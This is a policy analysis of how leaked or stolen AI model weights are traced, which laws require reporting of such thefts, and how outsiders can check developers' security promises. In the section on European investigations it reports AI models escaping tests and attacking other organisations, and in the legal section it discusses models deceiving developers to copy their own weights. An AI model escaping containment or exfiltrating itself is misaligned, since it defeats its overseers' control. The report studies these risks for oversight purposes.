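Nasery and colleagues solve this by planting each fingerprint in a random selection of copies. The colluders then have some fingerprints in common, which they can't detect by comparing answers. Suppose a developer has 2,000 fingerprints and plants each one in a random quarter of the copies. A leaked copy responds to about 500 of them. Any other recipient's copy contains only about 125 of those 500, so the developer can tell which copy leaked. Collusion narrows this gap. In an experiment with 2,048 copies and at least as many fingerprints, the method still almost always identified at least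 one of three colluders, but it isn't guaranteed to find all three.

A mark shows which copy leaked, but not who leaked it. One of the recipient's employees may have posted it, or a hacker may have taken it from the recipient's server. The developer had the marked copy first, so its own staff could also be responsible. A mark is a good reason to examine that recipient's access logs first, but it does not by itself justify punishing the recipient.

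Mensch said the Miqu file had a watermark, but did not say whether Mistral used it to trace the file to a customer's employee. In the Hugging Face thread *Might consider attribution*, one user asked whether quantising the model had removed the watermark. Another replied that Mistral had given partners the quantised version, in which case Mistral could have added the watermark after quantising.

### The missing reference copy

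The stronger tests all depend on something the developer of an unreleased model keeps secret: its weights, word probabilities, planted prompts or training order. Even comparing answers requires access to the source model. Miqu's finders could query Mistral-Medium, but someone who finds a model that only one company's researchers have used has nothing to compare it with.

Outsiders can still narrow down where a file came from by comparing it with public models. If it matches none of them and performs very well, it probably came from one of the few companies able to train such a model. Only the developer can confirm this, and it may not want to. Mistral's CEO, Arthur Mensch, confirmed a leak within days, but the model was old and Mistral had little to lose. A company that had promised governments it would protect its weights would have more reason to keep quiet.

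One remedy, described in *RAFP* (2025), is for the developer to publish a cryptographic hash of each fingerprint on a site that records the date. A hash is a short code that anyone can compute from a text but nobody can feasibly turn back into the text. If a suspect model later responds to a secret prompt, the developer reveals that fingerprint, and anyone can check it against the hash. The date shows that the developer didn't invent the prompt after seeing the suspect model.

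The training-order test needs the same precaution, because a dishonest claimant could rank documents by how well the suspect model predicts them and present that ranking as the order of its own training data. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers who don't want to disclose all their data reveal the order of one part, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that others can repeat the test.

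Hashes help a developer prove a leak, but they don't help an outsider if the developer stays silent. To let an outsider check, the developer would have to give the prompts themselves to a trusted examiner, who could try them on suspicious models without asking permission. A thief who broke into the examiner's systems would get the prompts but not the model. Giving the examiner the weights would allow stronger tests, but would also create another place to steal them from. If the suspicious model's file is public, it would be safer to run the test on the developer's secure servers while the examiner watches.

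The examiner also has to guard against dishonest developers. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes how a developer could craft a fingerprint that also works on other companies' models, register it with a date and then claim those models as its own. Checking the date doesn't expose the false claim, because the date is genuine. The *RAFP* scheme also tests each fingerprint on unrelated models to confirm that they don't respond. In *iSeal* (2025), a judge rather than the claimant sets the test questions.

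### What a false accusation costs

Even a good test produces many false alarms if the examiner searches widely. Suppose one of 1,000 chatbots runs on a stolen model. A test as good as Stemma has an 88% chance of catching it, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it also flags about ten others, so fewer than one in ten of the flagged chatbots would be running the stolen model. Zhang and colleagues warn that false positives can cause legal or reputational harm, and that nobody should use their test as the only basis for an accusation.

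In January 2026, the South Korean start-up Upstage was accused of copying a published model, rather than a leaked one. Upstage was one of five teams in a government programme for models that Korean developers train from scratch. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Seokhyun Ko, the head of another AI company, claimed on LinkedIn that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from a model by China's Zhipu AI. He cited a 96.8% similarity in one type of weight, called LayerNorm. Upstage's chief executive replied that these weights would look alike in any two models. The next day, Upstage showed its full training record in a public session streamed on YouTube, and Ko apologised the day after that.

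The dispute lasted three days, but it came just before an evaluation that would eliminate one of the five teams. *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* (Yoo, 2026) reports that it also led to a debate about whether the country should keep funding such models.

Upstage cleared its name by opening its records. A company accused of using a leaked model might have to reveal research secrets to clear itself, unless a trusted examiner could inspect them privately. Ko said he went public before cross-checking because the model was a matter of national interest. But he already had the weights he was comparing, and could first have measured the same similarity between a few models he knew were unrelated.

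## What the law requires

A developer that recognises its own weights online may have to tell a government. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, and these laws and the European Union's AI Act all deal with the security of weights. But the state laws generally require a company to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury.

### The four laws

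The state laws are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53; the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final text of the RAISE Act; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. In Europe, a voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. Euronews (2026) reports that most leading Western developers signed it, but Meta did not.

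| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, for models with a link to New York | The same as California | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful |
| Securing weights | Large developers publish and follow a security framework | The same, "in detail" | The same, from 2028 | Act: adequate cybersecurity. Code: specific measures |
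| When theft of weights is reportable | If it results in death or bodily injury | The same | The same | Act: if it leads to serious harm. Code: if it is a serious security breach |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Act: without undue delay. Code: 5 days for a serious breach |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
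| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Under the state laws, a developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Smaller developers must also report incidents, but they would not face a fine under these laws for hiding a reportable theft, because the fines apply only to large developers.

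A fine of $1 million is only about a thousandth of the cost of the biggest training runs. The European fine could be much higher. For a company with yearly sales of €20 billion, 3% would be €600 million.

### Do the laws cover unreleased models?

The state laws clearly cover unreleased models. California and New York define a developer as someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a sufficiently large model, and Illinois uses nearly the same words. These definitions apply whether or not the model has been released. Large developers must also explain how they manage catastrophic risks from "the internal use" of their models, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks.

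The laws are less clear about half-trained models. Suppose a thief takes a checkpoint saved 40% of the way through a planned training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The company already counts as a developer because it has started training. But training has used only 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations so far, so on a literal reading the law does not yet cover the model. A court might reject that reading, since the law is meant to protect such files. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and could suggest closing the gap.

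New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so it would not cover a secret model that a company builds and uses entirely in California. SB 53 has no such express limit (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

European law is much less certain. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market, meaning before the provider first makes them available in the EU. Zhang Ying argues in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), published on the Chinese site Huxiu, that this is a structural loophole. On that view, the Act doesn't require a developer to secure an unreleased model or report incidents involving it.

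Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, disagrees and warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act because it stays in-house. This is supported by one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, which exempts a company's own model from the duties only if its use is purely internal, is not essential to a product or service for others, and does not affect people's rights. An experimental model that only researchers use would probably qualify, but a secret coding model that writes much of a chatbot's software might not, because the company could hardly run the chatbot without it.

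### What developers must do to protect weights

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its practices for protecting "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. New York and Illinois copy this wording. None of the three laws sets a minimum standard, so a company with poor security can comply by describing it accurately.

The company must still follow the framework it writes. If the framework says that two people must approve every copy of the weights, and the company lets one engineer copy them alone, the state's attorney general can seek a fine even if nobody steals anything. This may encourage companies to write vaguely, because it is much harder to show that a company broke a promise of "appropriate access controls" than a promise of two approvals. A company can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes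 the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The EU's rules are closer to a real security standard. The AI Act requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it depends on. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumed this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice also agree to specify which attackers their security should stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. The 2023 White House pledge did not define the attackers.

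Signatories to the code must keep these protections until they publish or securely delete the weights, but the code exempts a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. The exemption is sensible because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model.

### Why a theft may not be reportable

All three state laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident". This includes unauthorised access to, modification of, or exfiltration of a model's weights, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A developer that knew a foreign intelligence service had copied its model would not have to tell the state unless it later learned that someone had been killed or injured as a result.

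A developer might never learn that someone was harmed with a stolen copy of its model. Suppose a thief copies a model in March and uses it in October to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The deadline for a report wouldn't start until the developer connected the attack to its stolen weights. By then the state would have lost seven months in which it could have warned hospitals or looked for the thief.

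A company must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the laws define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The model itself must also have done something dangerous, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight. If a person stole weights that cost $1 billion to train, the theft alone would not meet this definition.

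The reporting rules are stricter when a model steals its own weights than when a person steals them. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it, even if nobody is hurt. So a developer would probably have to report a model that tricked it in order to copy its own weights to an outside server, but would not have to report an employee who did the same if nobody was hurt.

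New York originally planned to go further. The earlier RAISE Act covered "compromise or release of model weights" where this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. The legal publisher Mondaq also lists unauthorised access to weights and "unauthorized use" of a model among the incidents it covered. Under that version, a company might have had to report stolen weights before anyone misused them. But Governor Kathy Hochul had already agreed with legislators to amend the act substantially when she signed it in December 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended version uses California's definition almost word for word.

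There is a case for requiring reports only after someone is harmed. Otherwise companies would have to report many minor events, and each report would put sensitive details about their security in another office that thieves could target. The number of reports is a reasonable concern for unauthorised use of models, since people share and steal passwords all the time. It is a weak concern for stolen weights, because no theft of weights from a leading developer's systems has ever been publicly confirmed. If such thefts really are rare, a duty to report all of them would create very little work.

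The AI Act's reporting duty also depends on harm. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. But the code, which is voluntary, treats the exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach that signatories should report within five days. It is the only one of the rules compared here that clearly calls for reporting a theft that causes no such harm.

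### Four invented leaks

The definitions are easier to compare when applied to specific leaks. In each example below, a large developer has signed the EU code, and the EU's rules apply to the model involved.

| Leak | California | New York | Illinois | EU AI Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hacker copies the weights, with no known harm | No report | No report | No report | Probably no report | Report within 5 days |
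| An engineer publishes source code by mistake | No report | No report | No report | No report | Probably no report |
| Strangers use a restricted model through a vendor | No report | No report | No report | Probably no report | Possibly a report |
| A draft announcement is left on a public server | No report | No report | No report | No report | No report |

Copying the weights meets every part of the state definition except the injury. The developer could still be fined if it had failed to follow its own framework, but it would not have to report the theft, even if the theft exposed that failure. Under the AI Act, regulators could argue that the theft was serious harm to property. The developer would reply that it still has its own copy, and that the Act covers harm caused by an AI system, not harm to the system's owner.

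Publishing source code by mistake falls outside the state definitions, however valuable the code is, because source code is not weights. The developer might have to file a report if attackers quickly used the published files to break into its systems, but that break-in would be a separate incident. The draft announcement falls outside the definitions most clearly, because it gives nobody the model or a way to use it.

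The strangers using a vendor's account are the most troubling case. They can use the model but never reach its weights, so the state laws' clause on unauthorised access does not apply, even if they use the model to injure someone. In that case the developer might have to report under a different clause, on "loss of control" of a model causing death or injury, but none of the laws defines "loss of control". It could mean only that a model has escaped human control, or it could also cover a model that unauthorised people are using. In Europe, the duty to report would depend largely on whether regulators considered the intrusion a serious cybersecurity breach.

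A developer might still have to report any of these leaks under other laws, for instance if the exposed files contained customers' personal data. It could also tell the authorities voluntarily, which might be wise if it wanted their help.

### Employees and outside finders

California and Illinois protect some employees who report their company. If an employee works on the risk of critical safety incidents, the developer may not punish them for telling the authorities about a violation of the law or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company, and must send them monthly updates on what the company is doing about those concerns.

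For whistleblower protection, California defines a critical safety incident more broadly, to include a theft of weights that causes only property damage. The broader definition affects which employees count as working on these risks, and so who gets the special protection, but it does not widen the duty to report thefts. An engineer who guards weights against commercial theft probably qualifies, but a salesperson who sees a colleague copying them probably doesn't. Other employees can still rely on the states' general whistleblower laws, and Illinois has amended its own to protect any employee who in good faith reports a violation of SB 315.

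New York's final law has no whistleblower section. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that earlier versions included whistleblower protections and independent audits, but legislators dropped both. Employees there would have to rely on the state's general law. The EU's whistleblower directive is broader in that it also protects contractors and people who work for suppliers, who may be the first to notice a leak through a vendor.

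The law does much less for outsiders who find a leak. Each state must give the public a way to report a critical safety incident, but while officials must review developers' reports, they only "may review" the public's. Stolen weights found on a file-sharing site would also not count as a critical safety incident if there were no sign that they had hurt anyone. The state could still pass on the warning, but it has no duty to.

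When a developer deploys a new model, it must also publish a way for people to contact it, which could be an ordinary email address. This duty does not apply to models the company keeps internal. None of the state laws requires a bug bounty or protects people from being sued for testing a developer's systems, so testers still depend on the company's own safe harbor, if it has one.

Auditors are the only outsiders with a right to inspect developers' internal operations. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law and follow their own frameworks. The auditor must be independent and have no financial interest in the company. Illinois is the first state to require such audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that an earlier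 version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

An auditor who visits once a year might well find that a company has stopped checking who can copy its model weights, but is unlikely to catch a leak in progress.

### The European investigations

The European Commission may soon test how far the AI Act applies to unreleased models. On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic after their models escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far only asked for information and was assessing both companies' replies.

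Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that the Commission was already in talks with the two companies in July. Its AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August and sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI and Anthropic had also volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and asked for more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) adds that the office's questions to developers include whether they run models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

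The companies risk a fine if they ignore these questions, even while they dispute whether the Act applies. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing an information request or giving misleading answers "is finable on its own".

Some lawyers argue that the research exemption puts both incidents outside the Commission's authority because they happened during testing. OpenAI's report supports this argument. Andrš quotes its statement that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the attack on Hugging Face. A model that OpenAI never meant to sell is a good candidate for the exemption.

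People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This argument is strongest for models that a company later sells, because it has to understand their risks before releasing them. The Act's research exemption also does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that this includes a test that reached real companies, even though neither developer intended it to.

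*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that developers may not have to report future ones. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident, so the case may not settle what happens when a company doesn't report one.

Although neither investigation would be about stolen weights, the same definition determines whether the Commission can act on an escaped research model and whether a developer must secure that model's weights. If the companies win on the exemption, the Act will give a model the least protection in the months before its release, when it would be most attractive to thieves.

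### Federal rules in the United States

The US government has tried twice to address the security of model weights directly. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to tell the government how they protected their weights, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. That month, the Commerce Department also issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. It announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, days before companies would have had to comply.

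Governor Gavin Newsom cited "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework" when he signed SB 53 that September, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Federal trade secret law, which prosecutors used against Linwei Ding, punishes theft but does not specify how developers should guard their files. Government contracts may set stricter security terms for companies that sign them, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with such a contract.

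The Trump administration wants a comprehensive federal law in place of separate state rules, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Such a law could require developers to report every theft of weights, but it could also replace the state laws with weaker rules. SB 53 already provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### Have the laws replaced the 2023 pledges?

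The companies that signed the White House pledge intended it to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. A company could argue that this happened in January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. That law covers the security of unreleased weights in nearly the same words as the pledge, and the word "substantially" means that the two need not match in every detail. The law also applies to all the largest developers that signed, and it enforces its requirements with fines. California's legislators noted that developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, and said that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was now necessary, which suggests that they saw the law as the next step after voluntary promises.

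Those details can also support the opposite reading. SB 53 requires a company to describe its own practices, but not to adopt the pledge's limits on access by job function or its insider threat programme. The state laws also don't require companies to encourage reports from outsiders, through bounties or otherwise. Smaller signatories may not count as large developers, in which case they would not have to publish a framework. And the companies made their promises to the federal government when it was hoping for legislation from Congress, so they may not have had one state's law in mind.

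The second reading is more convincing. A law that lets a company choose its own level of security does not cover substantially the same issue as a promise to reach a particular level, even if both mention unreleased weights. The argument that the pledge has ended is strongest for the general promise to invest in security and weakest for bounties. The EU's AI Act and its code come closer to replacing the promise on weights, but a European law presumably did not end a promise made in Washington.

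A court is unlikely to settle this, because the pledge was voluntary. A company that still accepts its 2023 promises could remove the doubt by copying them into the framework that SB 53 requires. California could then fine it for breaking them.

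## Can outsiders tell whether the promises are kept?

California can fine a company for breaking its own framework only if somebody finds out. Outsiders can't normally see how a developer guards its weights, so most of what they know comes from the developer itself. People who discuss these promises often run together three different claims:

- The company has a safeguard. Example: its systems won't copy the weights unless two people approve.
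- The company says it has the safeguard. Example: it describes the two approvals in a blog post.
- Somebody independent has checked. Example: an outside firm tries to copy the weights with one approval and fails.

Nearly all the public evidence is about what companies say, which may not match what they do. A company may have a safeguard it never mentions, or describe a rule that its engineers bypass every week.

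### What companies had disclosed by the end of 2024

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of the 2023 White House pledge. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on each. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, as of 31 December 2024, showed that it did what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish.

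Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. They settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. They call this agreement substantial, though two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time. They attribute much of the disagreement to the pledge's vague wording.

Three of the indicators concern weights: whether the company describes security practices for them, has an insider threat programme, and limits access to the staff who need it. Companies averaged 17% on these indicators, the lowest average for any of the eight commitments, compared with 52% across the whole pledge. Eleven companies scored zero, and none earned all three points.

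OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two points each. Anthropic was the only company to mention an insider programme. It did not get the point for limiting access because it described tools for managing access in its documents but did not say that they restricted access to the weights. OpenAI got that point by describing an internal service that controls who can access the weights.

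Another version of the paper gives the average for weight security as 22.9%, and the difference seems to come from Palantir. The paper's summary gives Palantir zero, but its detailed scores give it all three possible points by default, because the researchers knew of no frontier model it had developed. Across the 16 companies, the total is 8 points out of 48 (16.7%) if Palantir gets zero and 11 out of 48 (22.9%) if it gets three. Neither score is evidence about Palantir's security. Leaving the company out would give 8 points out of 45, or 18%.

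A zero means that the researchers found insufficient public evidence of a safeguard, not that the company has no safeguard. For example, Salesforce sells insider threat detection to other businesses but scored zero on that indicator because it did not say it used the service to protect its own AI systems. Meta also scored zero on weights, but Wang and colleagues judged each company on its flagship model, and Meta's was presumably a Llama model that anyone could download.

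The companies scored little better on outside reporting, averaging 34%, with eight at zero. These zeros are stronger evidence of a real gap, because a company may have good reason to hide how it guards its weights, but a bug bounty only works if outsiders know about it. Salesforce said publicly that its bounty met this part of the pledge but never specified that it covered the company's AI systems, so a researcher who found a flaw in one would have had to guess whether it qualified.

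Even a high score doesn't show that the pledge changed anything, since a company may have had the same safeguards before it signed. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report six months after making such promises, stating what they did for each one and what they would have done anyway.

### Ratings from 2025 and 2026

Later ratings cover more recent evidence, but they are even less specific about model weights. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. The scores measure what each framework commits the company to do, so a well-written promise can score well even if the company doesn't keep it. In an earlier round of SaferAI's ratings in 2025, no company scored more than 35%,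 and Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower than they had in October 2024.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, grades nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute gathered public documents up to 3 June 2026 and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven experts then graded each company. The table compares the overall scores with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in July 2025, and its December 2025 edition. The top mark is 4.3, and 2.0 is a C.

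| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |

None of the 37 indicators mentions the security of model weights in its name. One covers bug bounties, and the graders may have considered weights when they assessed how each framework treats risk, but the overall score doesn't show whether they did. Anthropic's score fell by only 0.01 between the last two editions, although the company rewrote its security promises in that time. The scores are a reasonable guide to how openly a company deals with risk in general, but they are not much help in judging whether a thief could steal its model.

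The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

### Which attackers the companies name

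A promise to secure weights is much easier to check if it names the attackers the security should stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that 11 of 12 published frameworks covered weight security, all but the one from Naver, a South Korean company. The frameworks vary greatly in precision.

**Anthropic** has been the most specific. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in May 2025 listed the attackers its ASL-3 standard should stop: politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees, and states using broad techniques not aimed at the company. Anthropic also listed attackers it did not expect to stop, including states that target it specifically, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated" insiders.

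Google DeepMind said in 2025 that it had reached SL2, the level its framework recommended. On RAND's scale, SL2 should stop a professional hacker looking for easy targets but not a criminal syndicate. That is a modest level, which makes the claim easier to believe. The essay *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* found the claim credible even though Google DeepMind gave no evidence for it.

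OpenAI promises "appropriate security controls" during the development of models that reach its "High" threshold for dangerous capabilities. According to the same essay, OpenAI did not say which attackers it thought it was protected against.

**Meta** sets its thresholds by how much a model would help someone carry out a catastrophic attack. In the version of its policy that METR quotes, Meta promises to stop developing a model whose critical risk it can't reduce. The thresholds specify how dangerous a model must be before Meta acts, but not how capable a thief Meta's security should withstand.

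xAI said its security was sufficient to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. This claim is more definite than Google DeepMind's, but the essay called it very implausible.

### How Anthropic's standard changed

Because Anthropic wrote down more than the others, outsiders can also see more of what it has taken back. According to its public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), the company amended a footnote about insiders on 14 May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3. Until then the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision. But insiders with access to the weights are best placed to steal them, so the change removed one of the hardest parts of the standard just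 before the company had to meet it.

A larger change followed in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the policy originally relied on "if-then" commitments, under which the company would introduce stricter safeguards, including against theft of the weights, if a model became capable enough to be dangerous in some way. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old rules required Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time.

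Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) separates what the company will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections. It includes security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" only in its recommendations for the industry, for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons or that could automate AI research. The company says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

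Anthropic's reason is that one careful developer can't make the world safe alone. If it paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. This is a fair argument about pausing but a weaker one about security, because strong security protects a company's own model whatever its competitors do. That protection achieves less, though, if a thief can steal an equally good model from a competitor.

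Dropping a promise that a company doesn't expect to keep has some merit, because outsiders can plan around an honest statement that SL4 is not guaranteed. But they can no longer hold Anthropic to the earlier promise. Outsiders will rarely catch a company breaking a standard that it can revise whenever the standard becomes inconvenient.

### The dispute over ASL-3

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security standard. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) starts from the list of attackers quoted above, which includes corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are corporations that run Claude in their data centres, so copies of the weights sit on many machines that Anthropic doesn't own.

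If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a team to steal the weights, the team could alter the records of who had entered a building, or redirect the traffic that sets up a new server so that the weights arrived on a different machine. It could then extract them from the machine's memory without hurrying. Habryka pointed out that Anthropic itself had published a paper on the measures data centres would need to prevent this, and that most of them were not yet standard practice. If such a team could succeed, Anthropic was not protected against every attacker on its list.

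Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections everywhere it ran its models, including in the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss particular partners. A second Anthropic employee said instead that the policy did not cover this kind of attack at all, because of the footnote amended in May. Clinton later pointed to the same footnote.

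Both answers can be true, because a company can apply its protections everywhere without claiming that they stop everyone. But the second answer holds only if people at Amazon, Google and Microsoft can count as Anthropic's "insiders".

The policy defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access. A data-centre manager might well fit that description. Habryka objected that everyone he had asked took "insider" to mean someone who works at Anthropic. He had expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people, and estimated that the broader reading would cover 2,000 to 3,000. Under that reading, Anthropic could also send its weights to the head of a competing company, and it would not have broken its policy if that person misused them.

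The Anthropic employee thought the broader reading was natural because people with authorised access pose similar problems whoever employs them. The employee also doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had such access. Habryka replied that the policy referred to access to the systems and did not mention authorisation. The employee conceded that the wording was puzzling, and said that people who could physically reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights were covered after all. The employee believed Anthropic was well protected against them, but had not been closely involved in checking the partners' security.

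Habryka had the stronger argument about the policy's wording. The policy listed "internal employees" among the attackers and then discussed insiders, so most readers would assume the two terms meant the same people. An organisation that wants to exclude the staff of three of the world's largest companies should say so plainly, which was the first remedy Habryka proposed. The employee agreed to push for a clearer version.

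The factual dispute is harder to settle. Another participant in the discussion noted that Amazon designs its servers so that none of its staff can read customers' data, and that the security firm NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of defeating such protections. GPUs keep weights unencrypted in their own memory, which supports his argument but doesn't show that a team could get at that memory unnoticed in a working data centre.

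The likelihood of theft hardly affects whether Anthropic kept its promise, because the standard described which attackers the company could withstand, with no exception for those unlikely to try. The second employee doubted that big technology companies have teams for stealing from their partners, and Habryka estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year. He did not think Anthropic was being especially reckless.

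The dispute began with one of the most detailed security promises any developer has made, and it involved Anthropic's own security staff. Outsiders still could not establish whether the company had kept the promise. They first had to find out what it meant, and then had to rely on the company's own statements for the rest. The meaning of "insider" has mattered more since January 2026, when California began requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. In August, Anthropic still treated sophisticated insiders as out of scope.

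### Does secrecy make checking impossible?

Developers have a serious objection to telling the public more. A thief who learns which monitoring product guards the weights can buy a copy and practise getting past it. Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness could weaken security, and Anthropic says this is why it describes its controls only in general terms.

The objection is strong for details such as network layouts, alarm settings and the names of the people who hold the keys, but much weaker for the existence of a safeguard. In October 2024, Anthropic listed 17 kinds of security control that it was planning or already using, including fake model weights planted as bait for intruders. A thief who reads this still doesn't know which files are fake, and may be more nervous about taking any of them. Wang and colleagues also note that at least one company earned a point on every indicator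 for weight security, so the others could probably disclose as much without putting their models at risk.

There are three ways to give outsiders better evidence while keeping the sensitive details private.

A company could publish security results instead of configurations, such as how many people can copy the weights or how long its security team took to notice the last test intruder. If it reported that 200 people could copy the weights, readers would know that it was far from RAND's SL3 benchmark of 20, but a thief would not learn who those people were.

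Anthropic has tried a limited form of this. In August 2026 it admitted that its security was not good enough for its more capable models. It also publishes safety goals and reports its progress on them, and in April 2026 it announced that it had met two. One was to launch a set of ambitious research projects. Meeting that goal showed that work had begun, but not that the weights were any safer. Google DeepMind has also reported a result, saying that it reached SL2, but readers cannot check this.

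Self-reporting can work to some extent. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed four ways it had fallen short of its own policy, such as finishing a round of tests three days late. All four concerned model testing rather than security. This could mean that its security fully met the policy, or that nobody had checked security as closely as testing.

An auditor could inspect the real systems, keep the detailed findings private and publish a short verdict, such as "meets SL3 except for staff vetting". Anthropic objected that the assessors who rated it at or just below SL3 had not seen its internal systems, and this kind of audit would answer that objection. NCC Group's review of Amazon's servers shows that an outside firm can publish a useful conclusion about a secret design, though the review covered only one part of one supplier's defences.

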